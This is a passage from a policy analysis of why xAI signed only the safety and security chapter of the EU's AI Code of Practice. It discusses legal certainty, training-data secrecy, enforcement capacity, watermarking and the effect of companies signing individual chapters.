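xAI had also already done some, but not all, of the work the safety chapter requires. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and fifteen other companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and xAI had a draft by February 2025. Its public framework had not yet covered harmful manipulation. Meta had made the same promise and published a framework. According to Campos, Meta was almost alone in publicly describing the disaster scenarios it was worried about, which is the kind of analysis the chapter requires. Meta was therefore closer than xAI to meeting the chapter's requirements in at least one respect, but still refused to sign it.

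Concern about training data is a better explanation, because both of the chapters xAI refused to sign touch on it. Yet refusing them gained xAI little, because it had to publish a summary of its training data whichever chapters it signed. In an interview in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), Bertuzzi identified that summary as the document most likely to expose developers to lawsuits from rightsholders, in the United States as well as Europe, and to investigations by data protection authorities.

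xAI also promised, in the chapter it did sign, to describe its training data to the AI Office. So if secrecy was the motive, xAI was probably more worried about competitors and rightsholders than about the regulator. That would be consistent with its argument in California.

### Legal certainty

Reuters described xAI's decision as partly about legal certainty, which companies that don't sign the Code lack. xAI may have chosen the safety and security chapter because that certainty is most useful there. A provider could argue with the AI Office for years about whether its evaluations were state of the art or its cybersecurity adequate. It is much easier to settle whether a provider has recorded a model's energy use.

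This explanation assumes that the safety duties are hard, which Bruegel denies. Campos, who went through the chapter commitment by commitment, argues more convincingly that they are. He thought protecting models from insider theft was such a large job that companies might not be ready by mid-2026. He also pointed out that no company publishes estimates of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, although the chapter requires companies to estimate this for the AI Office. The gaps in xAI's own framework suggest that the company did not find the work easy.

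xAI was also under some pressure to sign something. In Bertuzzi's account of July 2025, the Commission was in effect sorting companies into good guys and bad guys, and those that refused were "putting a target on your back". It could send informal questions from September and open a full investigation once its powers began. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) similarly concludes that many companies signed despite their protests because they did not want to risk non-compliance or damage to their reputations. These are claims about the industry, but they apply to xAI with some force. It had bought X in March 2025, and the Commission had been investigating X under the Digital Services Act since December 2023.

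Signing might also have helped xAI outside Europe. In a letter later that summer, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed parallel frameworks such as the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*. The letter came too late to have influenced xAI's decision. The safety chapter would presumably be the part that counted for a state law about catastrophic risk.

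The timing of xAI's framework fits this explanation well. The framework, which xAI modelled on the chapter, took effect about a month before the Commission could impose fines. A company that mainly wanted protection from enforcement would not have needed the framework much earlier.

xAI's response to a second EU code is also informative. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content covers the AI Act's duty to mark text, images and sound made by AI, and it too promises legal certainty and less paperwork. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories in November, including Meta and OpenAI but not xAI. Yet xAI announced that it would put an invisible watermark in Grok's text from 7 November to meet the AI Act's requirements, as the Chinese technology site IT Home reported in IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026). The watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's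 choice of tokens, which a detector can recognise and a reader cannot. xAI applies it in every region to customers who use Grok through its programming interface, though their administrators can turn it off for a particular model.

A watermark is fairly easy to demonstrate, because an official with the detector can test a piece of text for it. xAI therefore had less to gain from a code on watermarking than from one on safety.

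A wish for legal certainty can explain why xAI signed the safety chapter, but some other motive must explain why it refused the copyright chapter. The phrase "state-of-the-art technologies" in Article 53 is about as vague as anything in Article 55, so legal certainty should have been valuable for copyright too. xAI may have thought the copyright chapter demanded too much in return, given its complaint about over-reach.

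### A partial success for the Commission

Bertuzzi told Jahangir that when the Code came out, the Commission was under pressure to prove that the AI Act did not hold back innovation, and that the best proof would be well-known AI companies signing up. He expected that, as a last resort, the Commission might let companies adhere to parts of the Code to "save face" if too few accepted all of it.

MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out* reported that the Commission confirmed almost at once that companies could sign only some chapters of the code. Meta still refused to sign on 18 July, and MLex noted that its refusal came after this clarification. The option did not persuade Meta, but it may have persuaded xAI, another prominent critic.

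Whether letting companies sign individual chapters worked depends on what xAI would have done if it had to choose between the whole Code and nothing. The hostility of its post suggests it would have signed nothing. But Google made similar complaints about copyright and signed all three chapters, so xAI might have done the same.

The Commission gained some information. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of their work, Lisa Soder, of the think tank interface, and Ema Prović, an officer at the AI Office, argue that the Code gives the Office its first view of how the developers of the most advanced models manage risk. Incident logs and risk assessments could inform later policy. Because xAI signed, its reports should arrive in the same form as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes them easier to compare.

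The heaviest duties very probably applied to xAI already, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the Commission persuaded a critic to take them on. Meta signed the code on AI-generated content and xAI did not, so xAI is not consistently the more cooperative of the two.

### Cheap credit or a usable standard

A company with a weak safety record can get good publicity from signing a code long before anyone checks whether it has kept its promises. By August 2025, xAI appeared in lists of signatories beside Anthropic and Google. About five months later, people were using Grok to make fake images on X of strangers undressed.

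No prominent critic seems to have made this complaint about xAI's signature, but Campos made a general version of it. He expected the worst companies to "play hardball" and do as little as they could get away with, and he doubted that the EU alone could make them manage risk well, so he was more hopeful about the Code's effect on the best companies than on the worst.

The usual reply is that a signature gives regulators a standard to hold the company to. This is partly right. Had it not signed, xAI could have argued that harmful manipulation was too speculative a risk to assess, but signatories have agreed to assess it for every covered model. The standard is also becoming more precise. In its October 2026 report on Commitment 8, the European Commission interprets the chapter's general wording about responsibility, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns it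 into a detailed checklist. An official could check xAI's framework against that list and mark what is missing.

The chapter has also influenced xAI's written commitments. In the summer of 2025, Campos thought, but was not certain, that xAI had made no commitment to stop if a model was too dangerous. xAI's June 2026 framework includes such a commitment, but it depends on undefined risk tiers.

Campos also guessed that companies would have to fulfil about 75 per cent of the commitments by mid-2026. xAI's June 2026 framework matched four of the ten commitments reasonably well and parts of four others. The comparison is rough because his guess was about what companies do, while the framework is only xAI's published account of what it does.

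Several observers doubt that anyone can yet check compliance. Martino Lena objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions over which it has little power. Hungary has proposed an intrusive remedy, stationing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. In the open letter summarised by Uuk, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they say the EU should build the capacity to verify them, for example on compute and evaluation results. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, signed the letter, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

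*From Code to Compliance*, a July 2025 policy brief by Soder and Prović, argues that the Code's success depends on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

So far, the critics have the stronger case. In the sixteen months since xAI's announcement, the Commission has not publicly held the company to any commitment in the chapter. But the Commission gained the power to impose fines only four months ago, and it does much of this work confidentially.

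### Does choosing chapters weaken the Code?

Before any company had chosen a chapter, Bertuzzi told Jahangir that if companies can cherry-pick, all the leading developers might leave out the copyright measures or the ones on reducing risk. He said that part of the Code would then have no significance, and the Code could hardly become an international benchmark. In TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*, Giulio Uras, a lawyer at the Italian firm ADVANT Nctm, objected more broadly that a voluntary code "fosters fragmented compliance strategies".

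If ten large developers each proved their copyright compliance in their own way, the AI Office's small enforcement unit would have to learn ten different systems.

xAI was the only partial signatory on the European Commission's first list in August 2025, and it was still the only one in April and September 2026. Over the same period, the number of full signatories rose from 26 to 28 and then fell to 21. The Commission's list doesn't explain the fall. Companies may have withdrawn, merged or stopped offering models, but none switched to signing a single chapter.

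Other companies may have found xAI's option of signing one chapter unattractive, since it leaves a provider to prove its compliance on the subjects it finds most troublesome. A developer that dislikes the copyright chapter can also sign it and rely on its looser wording. Bruegel thinks signatories took comfort from "vague formulations" that leave the AI Office a lot of room for interpretation.

Signing only part of a code is not always a sign of weakness. The code on AI-generated content has one section for companies that make AI systems and another for organisations that use them, and the European Commission invites each organisation to sign the section that applies to it. The Commission counts 103 signatories of the first section and 219 of the second, so only 56 of the 266 organisations signed both. xAI, by contrast, left out two chapters of the general-purpose AI code that do apply to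 it.

At present, companies that sign nothing weaken the Code more than companies that sign only part of it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are absent from the September list, and xAI might well join them if the Commission stopped accepting single chapters. Bertuzzi's fear would be much more realistic if a large full signatory dropped a chapter. Google is the obvious candidate, given its complaints about copyright, and the first review of the Code would be a natural time to do it.
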